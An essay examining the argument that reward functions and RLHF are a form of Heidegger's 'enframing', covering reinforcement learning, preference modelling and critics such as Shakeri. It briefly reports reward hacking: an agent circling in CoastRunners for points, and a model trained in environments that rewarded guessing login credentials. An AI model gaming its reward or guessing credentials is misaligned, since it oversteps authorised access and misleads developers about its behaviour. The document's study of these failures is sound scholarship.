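# Reward functions and value specification as Heideggerian enframing: the argument and its critics

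## How AI systems are given goals, and who Heidegger was

Value specification means putting what people care about into a form that engineers can use to train an AI system. The engineers may write a rule that scores the system's behaviour, collect records of which outputs people judged better, or describe in ordinary language how the system should act. Some writers who draw on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) argue that this practice is an example of what he called enframing, a way of seeing in which everything, including human values, appears as a stock to be ordered and increased.

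### Agents, rewards and returns

The engineering side of the argument comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes the aim of the wider field as designing agents, which are systems that take in their surroundings and choose the actions most likely to achieve a goal.

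An agent in this sense can be very simple. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts with a thermostat. The state is the room's current temperature, and the action is turning the heater on or off. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, in this case 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "heat whenever the room is below 70". Strictly, a policy gives a probability to each possible action. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many runs, the training procedure shifts the policy towards whatever earned more reward, until the thermostat keeps the room near 70°F.

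The quantity that training tries to make as large as possible is the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the thermostat starts in a cold room, receiving a reward of 0 at the first step and 1 at each of the next three. The return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.44. A policy that warmed the room one step later would have a return of about 1.54 over the same period, so training favours the quicker policy. Outcomes usually depend partly on chance, so the target is the highest average return. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end.

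The reward function defines the agent's entire goal. The heating bill doesn't affect the reward unless somebody writes a term for it, and neither does the preference of an occupant with a fever who would like the room cooler. Lambert notes that in the classic setting, researchers treat the reward as a fixed part of the environment that the agent's designer cannot change. This is reasonable for a game with a printed score, but not when the designer has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

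### Learning the reward from people

The thermostat's reward can be written in one line, but nobody knows how to write the equivalent for a tactful letter or a helpful answer to a frightened patient. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to get around this difficulty. Lambert traces it to 2017 experiments in which Paul Christiano and colleagues had people choose between clips of an agent playing Atari video games. The method depends on people being able to recognise better behaviour even when they cannot define it.

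In 2022, OpenAI established the standard three-step method for training language models, the systems behind chatbots, with a model named InstructGPT. The method starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue a piece of text. When Lambert gives a base model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders.

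1. Engineers train the base model on example questions and answers, around ten thousand of them, so that it answers a question and then stops.
2. People look at two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. These records are the preference data. Engineers use them to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the model from step 1 with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score. For InstructGPT this step used 33,000 prompts.
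3. The model from step 1 writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the terms used for the thermostat example, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the complete answer is the action. An episode usually consists of a single answer, so there are no later rewards to discount, and engineers normally set the discount factor γ to 1.

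Step 2 needs a way to get from choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that people's choices reflect those scores with some noise:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that people will choose A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a gap of 3 would give about 0.95.

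Training runs this calculation in reverse, starting from the recorded choices and searching for the scores that make them as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose A and about 1.31 if the person chose B. If the person chose B, the adjustment that follows pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

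Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73 as scores of 2 and 1. An answer that scores 2 is therefore not twice as good as one that scores 1, and a score of zero has no special meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The score reflects whatever features of the answers the judges responded to. The data don't determine what the score should be for answers unlike any the judges compared.

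Engineers know this and limit how far training can push the policy toward a higher score. In step 3 they usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it started with. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. Since 2023 many have also used Direct Preference Optimization, which adjusts the language model directly from the pairs of answers, without training a separate reward model. Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem with fewer components. An objection to scoring what people value can therefore hardly be limited to reward models, since this method keeps the same objective without one.

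### Proxies and alignment

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want. The thermostat's reward is one, and so is the output of a reward model. The standard example of the gap between a proxy and the real aim is an agent that researchers trained to get the highest score it could in a racing game, CoastRunners. As Gabriel recounts, the agent went in circles, collecting a high score and never finishing the race. The score is a fair measure of success among players who are trying to win, but the agent was trained only to maximize it. Gabriel adds that even when a proxy is almost right, the outcome that scores highest on it may be disastrous by the standard people actually hold.

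*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) defines alignment as the technical work of making an AI system behave reliably in line with the values of a person or group. Gabriel divides the problem into the technical question of how to build values or principles into a system and the normative question of which ones it should have.

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, quote a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, gave in 1960, when AI was a new field. He said that anyone who builds a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is "the purpose which we really desire". Wiener's wording presupposes that people already have a purpose and can put it into a machine. Much of the engineering since then has worked on how to put it there.

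Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers could first build a system able to take on any values and somebody else could choose the values later. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum over time, and so does act utilitarianism, the moral theory on which the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Other moral ideas fit the method less easily. Some theories require only that people have enough of certain goods, and a right is a claim that a larger total elsewhere does not override. The method may therefore affect which values a designer is able to encode. Gabriel was writing in 2020, before laboratories trained models on written statements of principle, which can at least state a right. Still, although Gabriel's argument does not rely on Heidegger, its suggestion that a technique favours some values over others is close to what the Heideggerian critics say.

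### What laboratories train on in 2026

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Leading laboratories combine human comparisons with automatically checked tasks, grading by other models, and written descriptions of how a model should behave.

Developers still use human comparisons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, the company uses crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which covers an earlier generation of its models, lists human-preference data alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning data. People also supply other kinds of training material. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company may train on ChatGPT conversations, subject to users' privacy settings and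 opt-outs, and it had experienced professionals create examples of real office work.

In mathematics and programming, laboratories can often replace the judge with a program that checks whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. The result is the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used it on a large scale for its reasoning model R1 and then, as Lambert describes, finished with a stage that mixed checked problems with reward models trained on preferences. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions reinforcement learning with problem-solving and theorem-proving data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's reasoning models as trained to reason through reinforcement learning, and states that this reasoning helps them follow OpenAI's guidelines.

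Other models can also do the judging. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists AI feedback as a source of preference labels, along with human annotators, expert raters and task verifiers. Lambert treats a language model used as a judge as one kind of reward model. Less detail has been published about particular products. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes part of GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to "our grading during reinforcement learning" but does not describe the grader.

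Finally, developers can set out the values they want in written documents. Anthropic says its later training aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, a text in ordinary language that the company also uses in training.

An automatic check is a proxy like any other. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use practice environments had been rewarding the model for guessing login credentials. The model then showed related habits in environments outside the training set. The company audited the whole collection of practice environments and removed the faulty ones from future runs.

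The Heideggerian charge does not apply equally to every kind of reward in this mixture. When a program checks a proof, the reward represents correctness, and the only human value involved is the decision that correct proofs are worth having. When the reward comes from comparisons or a constitution, it represents what people care about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues judged in 2024 that preference-based approaches dominated both the theory and the practice of alignment. Checked tasks have since become more common, so the charge now applies to a somewhat smaller share of training, but a laboratory that wants a tactful assistant still has to specify tact some other way.

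### Martin Heidegger

Heidegger came from Meßkirch, a small town in Baden, and spent most of his career at the University of Freiburg. His lifelong subject was what he called the question of being. Beings are the things one can point to, such as a hammer, a forest or a person, and each science studies some of them. Heidegger asked what it means for any of them to be at all, and how they come to show up for people as the kinds of things they are. A forest can show up as timber, as a hunting ground or as somewhere to be alone, though none of these is an additional object in the forest.

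After 1945 he applied this question to technology. He gave a lecture on enframing in Bremen in December 1949, delivered a much revised version in Munich in 1953, and published it the next year as "The Question Concerning Technology".

Heidegger joined the Nazi party on 1 May 1933, ten days after his election as rector of Freiburg. He resigned the rectorship in April 1934 but remained a party member until the end of the war. He lost his post after the denazification hearings and could not teach again until 1951. In 1949 the French military authorities classed him as a *Mitläufer*, a fellow traveller. He wrote almost nothing about the Holocaust. Whether this record discredits his account of technology is a separate dispute.

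People read Heidegger in debates about AI because he criticized a way of seeing that he thought did not come from any particular machine and could not be cured by a better one. Reward functions raise his concern directly, because specifying one requires somebody to treat what matters to people as a quantity to increase. The alignment researchers Gabriel and Ghazavi allow that Heidegger may be right about enframing, which they describe as drawing forth possibilities that are hard to foresee or understand. They answer that some foresight is still possible, so designers remain responsible for what they build. That is a fair reply to fatalism about technology, but it does not answer the objection to reward functions, because a designer could foresee every consequence of a system and still have seen human values only as something to measure and increase.

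## Calculative thinking, enframing and standing reserve

Whether that objection holds against reward functions depends on what Heidegger meant by his terms, which are easy to misread in English. "Calculative thinking" can be mistaken for arithmetic, "standing reserve" for goods in a warehouse, and "enframing" for something machines do to people. He explained calculative thinking in a 1955 speech and the other two terms mainly in the 1954 essay.

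### Calculative thinking

Heidegger gave his *Memorial Address* in Meßkirch in October 1955, at a celebration of the local composer Conradin Kreutzer. He told his audience that people were in flight from thinking. He expected them to deny it and to point out, quite rightly, that nobody had ever planned and researched so much. He answered that planning and research are one particular kind of thinking, which he called calculative thinking. Someone who plans starts from given conditions, takes account of them with a purpose in view, and can therefore count on a definite result. The planner then moves on to the next prospect, which is more promising or more economical.

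Heidegger said explicitly that calculative thinking remains calculation even when it uses neither numbers nor a computer. A host who seats a rich guest beside a museum director in the hope of a donation is calculating in this sense, though there is no sum to work out. The definition also seems to exclude some uses of numbers, although Heidegger does not say so. For example, a child who keeps counting to find out whether the numbers ever stop isn't trying to secure anything. So designers would not leave calculative thinking merely by describing a system's goals in ordinary language instead of as a score, and using a score does not show that they are only calculating.

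Heidegger thought calculative thinking was indispensable, but he feared that people might one day accept and practise it as the only kind of thinking. He said its advance had already changed how the world appeared to people, with nature becoming "a gigantic gasoline station" for industry. He traced this relation to the world to seventeenth-century Europe.

### Technology as a way of revealing

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger begins with two ordinary answers to the question of what technology is: it is a means to an end, and it is a human activity. He accepts both as correct. A radar station is more complicated than a weather vane, but people built both for a purpose. He argues, however, that a correct statement about a thing can still miss its essence, or what it most fundamentally is. Just as the essence of a tree is not another tree, he thinks the essence of technology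 is not anything technological. He also thinks the ordinary answers mislead people in practice. If they see technology only as a means, they treat controlling it as the whole problem, and they try harder to master it the more it seems to escape their control.

Heidegger then asks what a means is. A means brings something about, so he turns to the four causes that philosophers have taken from Aristotle. His example is a silver chalice. The silver is its matter, the shape of a chalice is its form, the religious rite that calls for it is its end, and the silversmith makes it. Heidegger believes the Greeks saw the chalice as indebted to all four, whereas modern readers tend to count only the silversmith as a cause, because they think of a cause as whatever produces an effect. In his account, the silversmith considers the other three and gathers them so that the chalice can appear. He calls this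 bringing-forth, his translation of the Greek *poiesis*, and he includes in it a blossom that opens by itself. Whatever is brought forth passes from concealment into view, so bringing-forth is a kind of revealing. Technology is therefore a way of revealing too, since making things is a form of bringing-forth.

The argument relies heavily on the history of Greek words, but a reader who distrusts etymology can reach a similar conclusion without it. Plunkett (2024), in *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as "Resource"*, explains revealing through Heidegger's earlier idea of a world, meaning a background of shared practices, ideas and social structures that makes everyday activity intelligible. People grow up in this background without choosing it, and because of it a hammer or a river already means something to them. Plunkett suspects that such insights are easier to defend as social psychology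 than as discoveries about the essence of human beings. Even on that modest reading, a new technology can change what people take a river to be, as well as what they can do with it.

### Challenging-forth

Modern technology also reveals things, but Heidegger says it does so by challenging-forth rather than bringing-forth. It demands that nature supply energy which people can extract and store. He exempts the old windmill, because its sails depend entirely on the wind and the miller does not unlock energy from the air in order to store it. In a mining region, by contrast, the earth shows up as a coal district and the soil as a mineral deposit. Farming has also become a form of challenging-forth. The peasant planted seed and watched over its growth, whereas agriculture is now "the mechanized food industry".

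Coal is mined and stockpiled so that the sun's warmth stored in it is ready for use. That warmth makes steam, and the pressure of the steam turns the wheels that keep a factory running. Each stage exists for the sake of the next, and the whole sequence tends towards the greatest yield at the least expense.

Heidegger's best-known example is the hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. Water pressure turns turbines, which drive machines that generate a current, and a power station sends the current through a network of cables. The old wooden bridge that had joined the banks for hundreds of years fitted the river, but Heidegger thinks the power plant reverses this order. The Rhine is now a supplier of water power because of what the power station is. He contrasts this with "The Rhine" as the title of a hymn by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin. To the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape,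 he replies that perhaps it is, but only as something for a tour group to inspect on a visit that the holiday industry has ordered. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) extends the point to people who go on holiday to "recharge" so that they can be more productive when they come back.

Heidegger lists five operations that make up challenging-forth. He does not match them to an example one by one, but in a coal-fired electricity system they would look roughly like this:

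1. Unlocking: miners dig out the coal and so gain access to its energy.
2. Transforming: a power station turns the coal into heat, steam and electric current.
3. Storing: the operator keeps a supply ready for later use. (With coal this mostly happens before the burning, so the order is not strict.)
4. Distributing: cables carry the current to factories and homes.
5. Switching about: controllers redirect it as demand changes.

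All five aim to regulate the energy, by steering the interlocking paths it takes, and to secure it, by making certain of the supply. Heidegger calls regulating and securing the chief characteristics of challenging-forth, and they are more informative than the list. The Rhine plant fits the list badly, since a plant set into a river's current stores little water for later. It resembles the coal stockpile because people plan around both as supplies they can count on.

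### Standing reserve

Whatever people reveal in this way becomes standing reserve (*Bestand*), which Heidegger defines as standing by, immediately at hand, so as to be on call for further ordering. *Bestand* ordinarily means a stock or store in German, but he says he means more than that.

Heidegger contrasts standing reserve with an object. The German for "object", *Gegenstand*, suggests something that stands over against a person, who can examine it. An airliner on a runway is an object when someone looks at it as a machine. As standing reserve, it is there to ensure the possibility of transport, and every part has to be ready for take-off. In a 1969 seminar at Le Thor, recorded in *Four Seminars*, he added that standing reserve has to be orderable and replaceable but need not last long. He observed that people now change their clothes because they were only ever the outfit of the moment,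 rather than because they have worn out. On Andrew Mitchell's interpretation, summarised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Fourfold*, standing reserve does not really stand at all, because it is always on its way to somewhere else.

A commodity is different again, because it is something people exchange. Marx asked how they can treat a quantity of one thing as equal to a quantity of another. He concluded that they must be measuring both by something that is not a physical property of either, which he called value. Martínez Zarazúa (2022), in *When Things Impoverish*, argues that Marx and Heidegger were describing the same loss, in which the particular qualities of things stop mattering. The resemblance is close, but "commodity" and "standing reserve" do not cover the same cases. Fuel in an army's depot is standing reserve, since it is on call and any barrel will do, but it is not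 for sale. A portrait at an auction is a commodity, but the bidders want that particular portrait, so it is not standing reserve. Heidegger himself blurred the distinction in a later seminar in *Four Seminars*, where he said that strictly speaking there are no longer any objects, only "consumer goods".

### Enframing

Enframing is the way of revealing in which people are called on to order everything as standing reserve. Heidegger's word for it is *Gestell*, which in everyday German means a rack or frame. He connects it to the verb *stellen*, to set or place, and to the prefix *Ge-*, which indicates a gathering, as in *Gebirg*, a chain of mountains. Translators have not settled on an English equivalent. *Constellating Technology* gives "the Enframing", "the Positionality" and "the Set-Up". Plunkett leaves the word in German, following the Heidegger scholar Julian Young, who objected that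 "enframing" sounds like something a person does.

Heidegger distinguishes enframing from machinery. Rods, pistons and chassis belong to technology, but assembling them never produces enframing. He says that turbines and radio transmitters are not instances of enframing in the way that oaks and beeches are instances of trees. He thinks enframing was already at work before power machinery existed, in seventeenth-century physics, which treated nature as a system of forces that could be calculated in advance. In *Positionality*, a 1949 lecture, he reversed the usual view by claiming that modern natural science is an application of the essence of technology. He knew that the science came before the machines, and he replied in 1954 that chronology does not settle the question. That reply makes his claim very hard to check, because he would not count the historical order as evidence against it.

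Enframing also differs from greed. In *Positionality*, Heidegger says that the ordering of things aims at whatever can be put on order, not at spoils and profit. He adds that people inevitably see it as human exploitation, but that this is an illusion. For example, staff at a clinic that makes no money can still talk about its supply of patients. Plunkett, drawing on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, describes a system of production that has no goal outside production itself and that nobody has to have planned. In Heidegger's view, people do the ordering, but they did not decide that the world should show up as something to order. He also denies that this makes enframing a fate they are compelled to follow.

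### People as standing reserve, and the danger

Heidegger asks whether people, if they are called on to order everything, do not belong to the standing reserve even more than nature does. He points to the phrase "human resources" and also gives the example of a forester who measures felled timber and seems to walk the same woodland paths as his grandfather did. Whether he knows it or not, the forester now works to the orders of the timber industry. The industry must deliver cellulose to meet the demand for paper, which goes to newspapers and magazines. They lead the public to swallow what they print, so that a particular set of opinions is available on demand.

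In this example Heidegger says that profit-making commands the forester, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that ordering has nothing to do with profit. Lotz (2013), in *Reification through Commodity Form or Technology*, raises a similar objection. He argues that Heidegger's descriptions of modern life imply capitalist structures, but that Heidegger's philosophy cannot explain how enframing is connected with them. Lotz thinks Marx's account of the commodity better explains why people come to treat things and one another in this way. The forester example does seem to support Lotz more than Heidegger, since nobody would be ordering the forester's work without a market in paper.

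Heidegger says that people can never be *mere* standing reserve, because they take part in the ordering. But he says they may come very close to this while thinking of themselves as lords of the earth.

This, rather than the possibility that machines might kill people, is part of what he calls the danger. Where enframing prevails, he writes, it "drives out every other possibility of revealing", starting with bringing-forth. People then stop noticing that they see things in one particular way, and take the river to be a supply of power just as they take it to be wet. Plunkett interprets this as a loss of self-understanding. For Heidegger, human beings are the ones to whom things show up as meaningful in one way or another, and they cannot understand this about themselves if only one way seems possible.

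Heidegger's claim is much stronger than the familiar complaint that modern people are too fond of efficiency, and he gives less support for it. The Rhine example shows that engineers can treat a river as a power supply, but not that people can no longer read Hölderlin's hymn and see something else, which Heidegger evidently could. Plunkett therefore takes him to mean that enframing largely crowds out other ways of seeing things. Whether a single essence can cover so many different technologies is also disputed.

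### Three hard cases

Plunkett, again drawing on Dreyfus, gives the most usable test of whether something has become standing reserve. People have always used things *as* resources, the way millers used the wind, but under enframing a thing *is* only a resource.

A modern wind turbine is hard to classify by the wording of the 1954 essay. Its blades need the wind just as the old sails did, and without a battery it stores nothing, so if storage made the difference it would belong with the windmill. But it is orderable, because developers choose its site from wind measurements, and the grid operator forecasts its output and treats a megawatt from it as interchangeable with a megawatt from gas. Still, inspecting the turbine could not show whether the wind has become nothing but a resource. That depends on whether the people living nearby still know the wind in other ways, such as when it keeps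 them awake in January or makes a walk along the cliff worth taking. Plunkett specifies that the old windmill escaped enframing as people used it in a pre-industrial world, which leaves open whether the same mill would escape it today.

A medieval grain store raises the opposite difficulty. The villagers stored grain, distributed it, regulated how much each household took and secured themselves against famine. Heidegger would presumably answer that standing reserve is more than stock, and that this grain was meant for winter bread and spring sowing and had a place in the tithe and the harvest feast. That answer works less well for a landowner who held grain back in a bad year and waited for the price to rise. Plunkett reports, following Young, that Heidegger saw a tendency towards enframing in every kind of technology and thought that only the modern kind realised it fully. That would account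 for the landowner, but it turns the sharp contrast between the windmill and the coal district into a difference of degree.

The website For Work / Against Work reproduces a passage of Heidegger's 1949 lecture in which men and women have to report for a work service, and one person positions another by demanding information and an accounting. A census of men of military age, taken to find out how many the army can call up, fits this description well, although it involves no energy. Another census may ask many of the same questions to give each district its fair number of seats in parliament, but it counts each resident as a citizen with a claim to be represented. Measuring people and adding them up is therefore not enough for enframing, and someone who says that a reward function is a case of it has to point to something beyond the number. Asking the designers what they had in mind would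 not be enough either, since Heidegger's forester serves the paper industry without having to know it. The evidence would have to come from the practice as a whole, particularly from whether it leaves room for people to treat what they value as anything other than a quantity to increase.

### Meditative thinking and releasement

In the *Memorial Address*, Heidegger distinguished calculative thinking, which considers what can be done with things, from meditative thinking, which considers what they mean, and said that people need both. Meditative thinking takes practice, sometimes more effort than calculation, and patience like that of a farmer waiting to see whether the seed will come up. He insisted that anyone can do it. It need not be lofty, and his listeners could begin with whatever lay close to them, including the piece of ground they lived on. He expected some of them to object that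 such thinking is no use in practical affairs, and he did not try to show that it is.

Heidegger called the attitude that goes with it releasement (*Gelassenheit*), an old word that German mystics such as Meister Eckhart had used for letting go of the world and giving oneself to God. He used it for living with technical devices while saying both yes and no to them. A person uses them, since everyone now depends on them, but denies them the right to dominate and stays free to let go of them at any time. The forester could measure his timber, send the figures to the mill, and still know the wood as the place his grandfather walked. Releasement goes together with what Heidegger called openness to the mystery, which means staying alert to the possibility that technology has a meaning nobody has yet understood.

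Heidegger did not say that people should give up technology. He told the audience in Meßkirch that it would be foolish to attack it blindly and shortsighted to condemn it as the devil's work. In *The Turning*, he says that technology will not be done away with even if enframing gives way to another kind of revealing. He compares that change to getting over grief. He thinks people cannot bring the change about on their own, although it cannot happen without them, and that nobody can predict when it will come. At the end of the 1954 essay he suggests, without promising, that art might help to prepare for it, since the Greeks used one word, *techne*, for both craft and fine art.

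This gives an engineer little practical guidance. Heidegger told his listeners in 1955 that no commission of statesmen, scientists and technicians could brake or direct the course of history in the atomic age, so it is unsurprising that he offered no design standard. Releasement is also difficult to observe. Two foresters might measure the same timber by the same method and sell it to the same mill, though only one of them does so with releasement. The nearest thing to an outward sign in the speech is that that forester could put down the measuring tape at any time.

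## The argument that specifying a reward is enframing

Heidegger never discussed reward functions. Most writers who have applied his account of enframing to AI discuss AI in general, and few look closely at how engineers train it. The fullest treatment is *The Metaphysics We Train*, in which Shakeri (2026), a data scientist at the University of Virginia, examines the assumptions about the world behind some of the standard equations of machine learning.

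### Loss functions and the voice of the public

Shakeri calls the exercise an interpretive mapping, claiming that certain training procedures resemble things Heidegger described but explicitly denying that they are the same. For instance, a neural network does not feel anxiety. This caution makes the paper easier to accept but harder to test, because a resemblance may not imply anything further.

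The argument starts from Heidegger's view that scientists must settle what can count as a phenomenon before they can measure anything. Newton had to treat nature as bodies in space and time obeying mathematical laws before he could measure a force. Physicists can at least argue about Newton's assumptions, because he wrote them down. A trained network's assumptions build up through millions of small adjustments, and nobody states them. Once in use, the network can also change the behaviour it predicts, as when a recommender system influences what people watch.

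In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger used *das Man*, or "the They", for the anonymous public whose standards people follow when they do what one does and think what one thinks. He called its effect levelling, because it reduces exceptional possibilities to the average. Shakeri finds a parallel in loss functions, which score a model's errors. Training minimizes the loss, just as it maximizes a reward.

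The clearest case is squared error. Suppose half the people in an office want the room at 64°F and half want it at 74°F, and a model has to predict what an occupant wants with a single number. A guess of 64 is right for half of them and ten degrees off for the rest, so the average squared error is 50. A guess of 69 is five degrees off for everyone, so the average is 25. Training therefore settles on 69, which nobody wants. Shakeri accepts that squared error is working as intended here and that engineers have other methods that would report both temperatures, but the argument is that this loss treats a real difference between people as error.

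Shakeri thinks RLHF perfects the levelling. It trains a model on the pooled preferences of anonymous crowd workers and penalises idiosyncratic or abrasive answers, so the model speaks in "the literal voice of *Das Man*". Shakeri objects to the kind of speaker this produces, one whose character is a statistical product, but not to the engineers' aims, such as reducing harmful outputs.

RLHF can favour the majority more than Shakeri's word "average" suggests. Suppose 60 of 100 judges prefer a blunt answer and 40 prefer a gentle one. The Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of about 0.41 between the two scores, since 1/(1 + exp(−0.41)) is about 0.6. A system trained only to maximise the score would then give the blunt answer every time, which is the majority's choice rather than an average. The penalty for moving away from the starting probabilities softens this. If both answers were equally likely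 at the start, the system would choose the blunt one 60% of the time with a penalty coefficient β of 1, and about 98% of the time with a β of 0.1. How much the minority loses therefore depends on β, which the engineers choose.

Shakeri makes a similar argument about attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier words when it predicts the next one. A formula called softmax turns the scores of those words into shares that add up to 1. Each word therefore counts only relative to the others, and nothing can count without being comparable. The argument seems weak here, since the shares reflect which words help with a prediction, not what matters to anybody. It has more force when applied to the Bradley–Terry formula, which is softmax for two items, because there the items are answers that people have judged.

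### Why refinements do not count as an escape

Engineers can reply that they have better tools than squared error. Shakeri agrees, and argues that the better tools still belong to enframing. One example is fairness. Engineers who want a model to treat two groups alike can minimise its loss on condition that the disparity between the groups stays within a limit:

minimise L(θ) subject to d(G₁, G₂) ≤ ε

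Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, L for its loss, d for the measured disparity between groups G₁ and G₂, and ε for the limit on that disparity. Shakeri objects that justice has become one more quantity to trade against accuracy. Every such constraint has a multiplier, which gives the rate at which loosening the limit would lower the loss.

That is only partly right. The multiplier gives the rate at which the loss would fall if the designer loosened the limit slightly, but a designer can calculate that rate and still refuse to loosen the limit. While the limit stands, no gain in accuracy permits a disparity above ε, which is close to how a right works. Shakeri's argument is stronger when applied to the decisions made before the optimisation. Somebody has to decide that d measures injustice and that a disparity just under ε is acceptable, and a person who has suffered an injustice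 may reject both decisions.

Bayesian methods assign a probability to each of many possible settings of a model, which gives a measure of the model's uncertainty. Shakeri replies that these methods measure uncertainty only within the model's framework and cannot assess whether that framework suits the matter at hand. Shakeri gives the same reply to interpretability research, which tries to find out what a model is responding to. All these methods, Shakeri writes, "improve calculation without questioning the primacy of calculation itself".

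This reply is too general, because it would apply to any engineering method. Heidegger defined calculative thinking so broadly that it covers any planning towards a definite result, including a better planning method. We can't infer from this whether the better method still does harm. Shakeri does name some practices that resist optimisation, including a right to contest an automated decision and have a person review it, and design work led by the communities a system will affect. These are more informative because an institution can choose whether to adopt them.

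### Care, and alignment as a pseudo-problem

Shakeri then asks why AI systems cannot question their own objectives, and describes three kinds of failure without naming particular systems. A hospital triage algorithm cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients. A policing model that maximises arrests keeps sending officers to neighbourhoods they already over-police. A recommender that maximises engagement learns to promote outrage. The usual technical explanation is that the designers gave each system the wrong objective. Shakeri calls this true but incomplete, because a person in the same position might stop and wonder whether to optimise at all.

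On this account the systems lack care (*Sorge*), Heidegger's name for the way things matter to beings who know they will die. A middle manager who schedules staff by algorithm may feel that something is wrong even while scheduling them correctly. Shakeri concludes that "unless a model can rot, it cannot care." Even the discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, does not represent mortality.

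It is doubtful that this explains much. Shakeri says the appeal to care is a diagnosis of what kind of entity is prone to such failures, not a causal alternative to the technical account. Yet a language model can decline to rank patients by cost, and give reasons, if its developers have trained it to. Shakeri could answer that the refusal is another trained output and that nothing is at stake for the model. That may well be true, but then the absence of care no longer predicts what the model will do.

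Shakeri concludes that alignment is a pseudo-problem. The argument is that values have no common measure, and that encoding them as optimisation targets misunderstands what they are because it "transforms them into resources to be maximized". Shakeri proposes that people instead treat AI as equipment, like a hammer that its user hardly notices while hammering. Engineers would calibrate it to serve the particular person responsible for using it. A human would make any decision with irreversible consequences because, in Shakeri's view, only someone who can suffer from being wrong has anything at stake.

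Calibration still leaves much of the problem of specifying values, though. Anthropic found that some practice environments had rewarded a model for guessing login credentials. Even if it had called this a calibration error, it would still have needed to know what the model should do when it encountered a locked account, which depends on what users want and what they are entitled to authorise. Shakeri narrows the task, since serving one responsible person is easier than serving humanity, but engineers still have to specify what serving that person means.

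### Other Heideggerian accounts of AI

In *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), the philosopher Iain Thomson discusses AI much more generally and does not examine reward functions or preference data. He argues that "artificial intelligence" also names a fake intelligence that people now have. They have become very good at calculating means to ends and have come to think of their own minds as something to measure and optimise. He mentions OpenAI's former team for controlling superhuman systems, but only as news.

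One of Thomson's footnotes nonetheless bears directly on value specification. Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher had written that people must shape the future of AI "with our values". Thomson replies that a large part of the problem is the belief that people can and should control the future by imposing their values on it. If he is right, people make the mistake before anyone writes a reward, when they think of what matters to them as values they can apply to things.

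Other writers use Heidegger for different purposes. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) applies his account of a meaningful world to the architecture of language models to explain why they make things up. Heideggerian writing on AI ethics can recommend releasement towards hiring software or predictive policing without considering how engineers choose a training objective. Bratton (2023) does discuss alignment in *After Alignment*, a London talk whose transcript Antikythera has published, but he thinks Heidegger was wrong to lament that technical reason estranges people from the world as they intuitively find it. For Bratton, this estrangement is how people find out where and what they are, as they did when Copernicus showed that the earth was not at the centre of the universe.

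### The argument in five steps

None of these writers sets out the case against value specification step by step. The following reconstruction combines Shakeri's points with Heidegger's account of standing reserve, in the strongest form these sources seem to allow.

1. To train a system on a reward, engineers need outcomes ranked on one scale.
2. To get that ranking for things people care about, they gather human judgements and store them for further use.
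3. Whatever has this form shows up as something to increase, and whatever does not fit drops from view.
4. As systems pursue the measure, people adjust to it.
5. Repairs that keep the form of optimisation inherit steps 1 to 4.

The conclusion is that the failure belongs to specifying values as such, and not to this or that bad reward.

Suppose a company wants an assistant that writes tactful letters of condolence. Step 1 is mathematical. If every letter has a score, then for any two letters, either one scores higher or they tie. The scores therefore cannot record that two letters are tactful in ways nobody can compare. This is certain, but whether scoring distorts tact depends on what tact is like. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar point without Heidegger, using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. It argues that RLHF pools judges with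 incompatible values and puts those values on an arbitrary common scale, "laundered through statistics".

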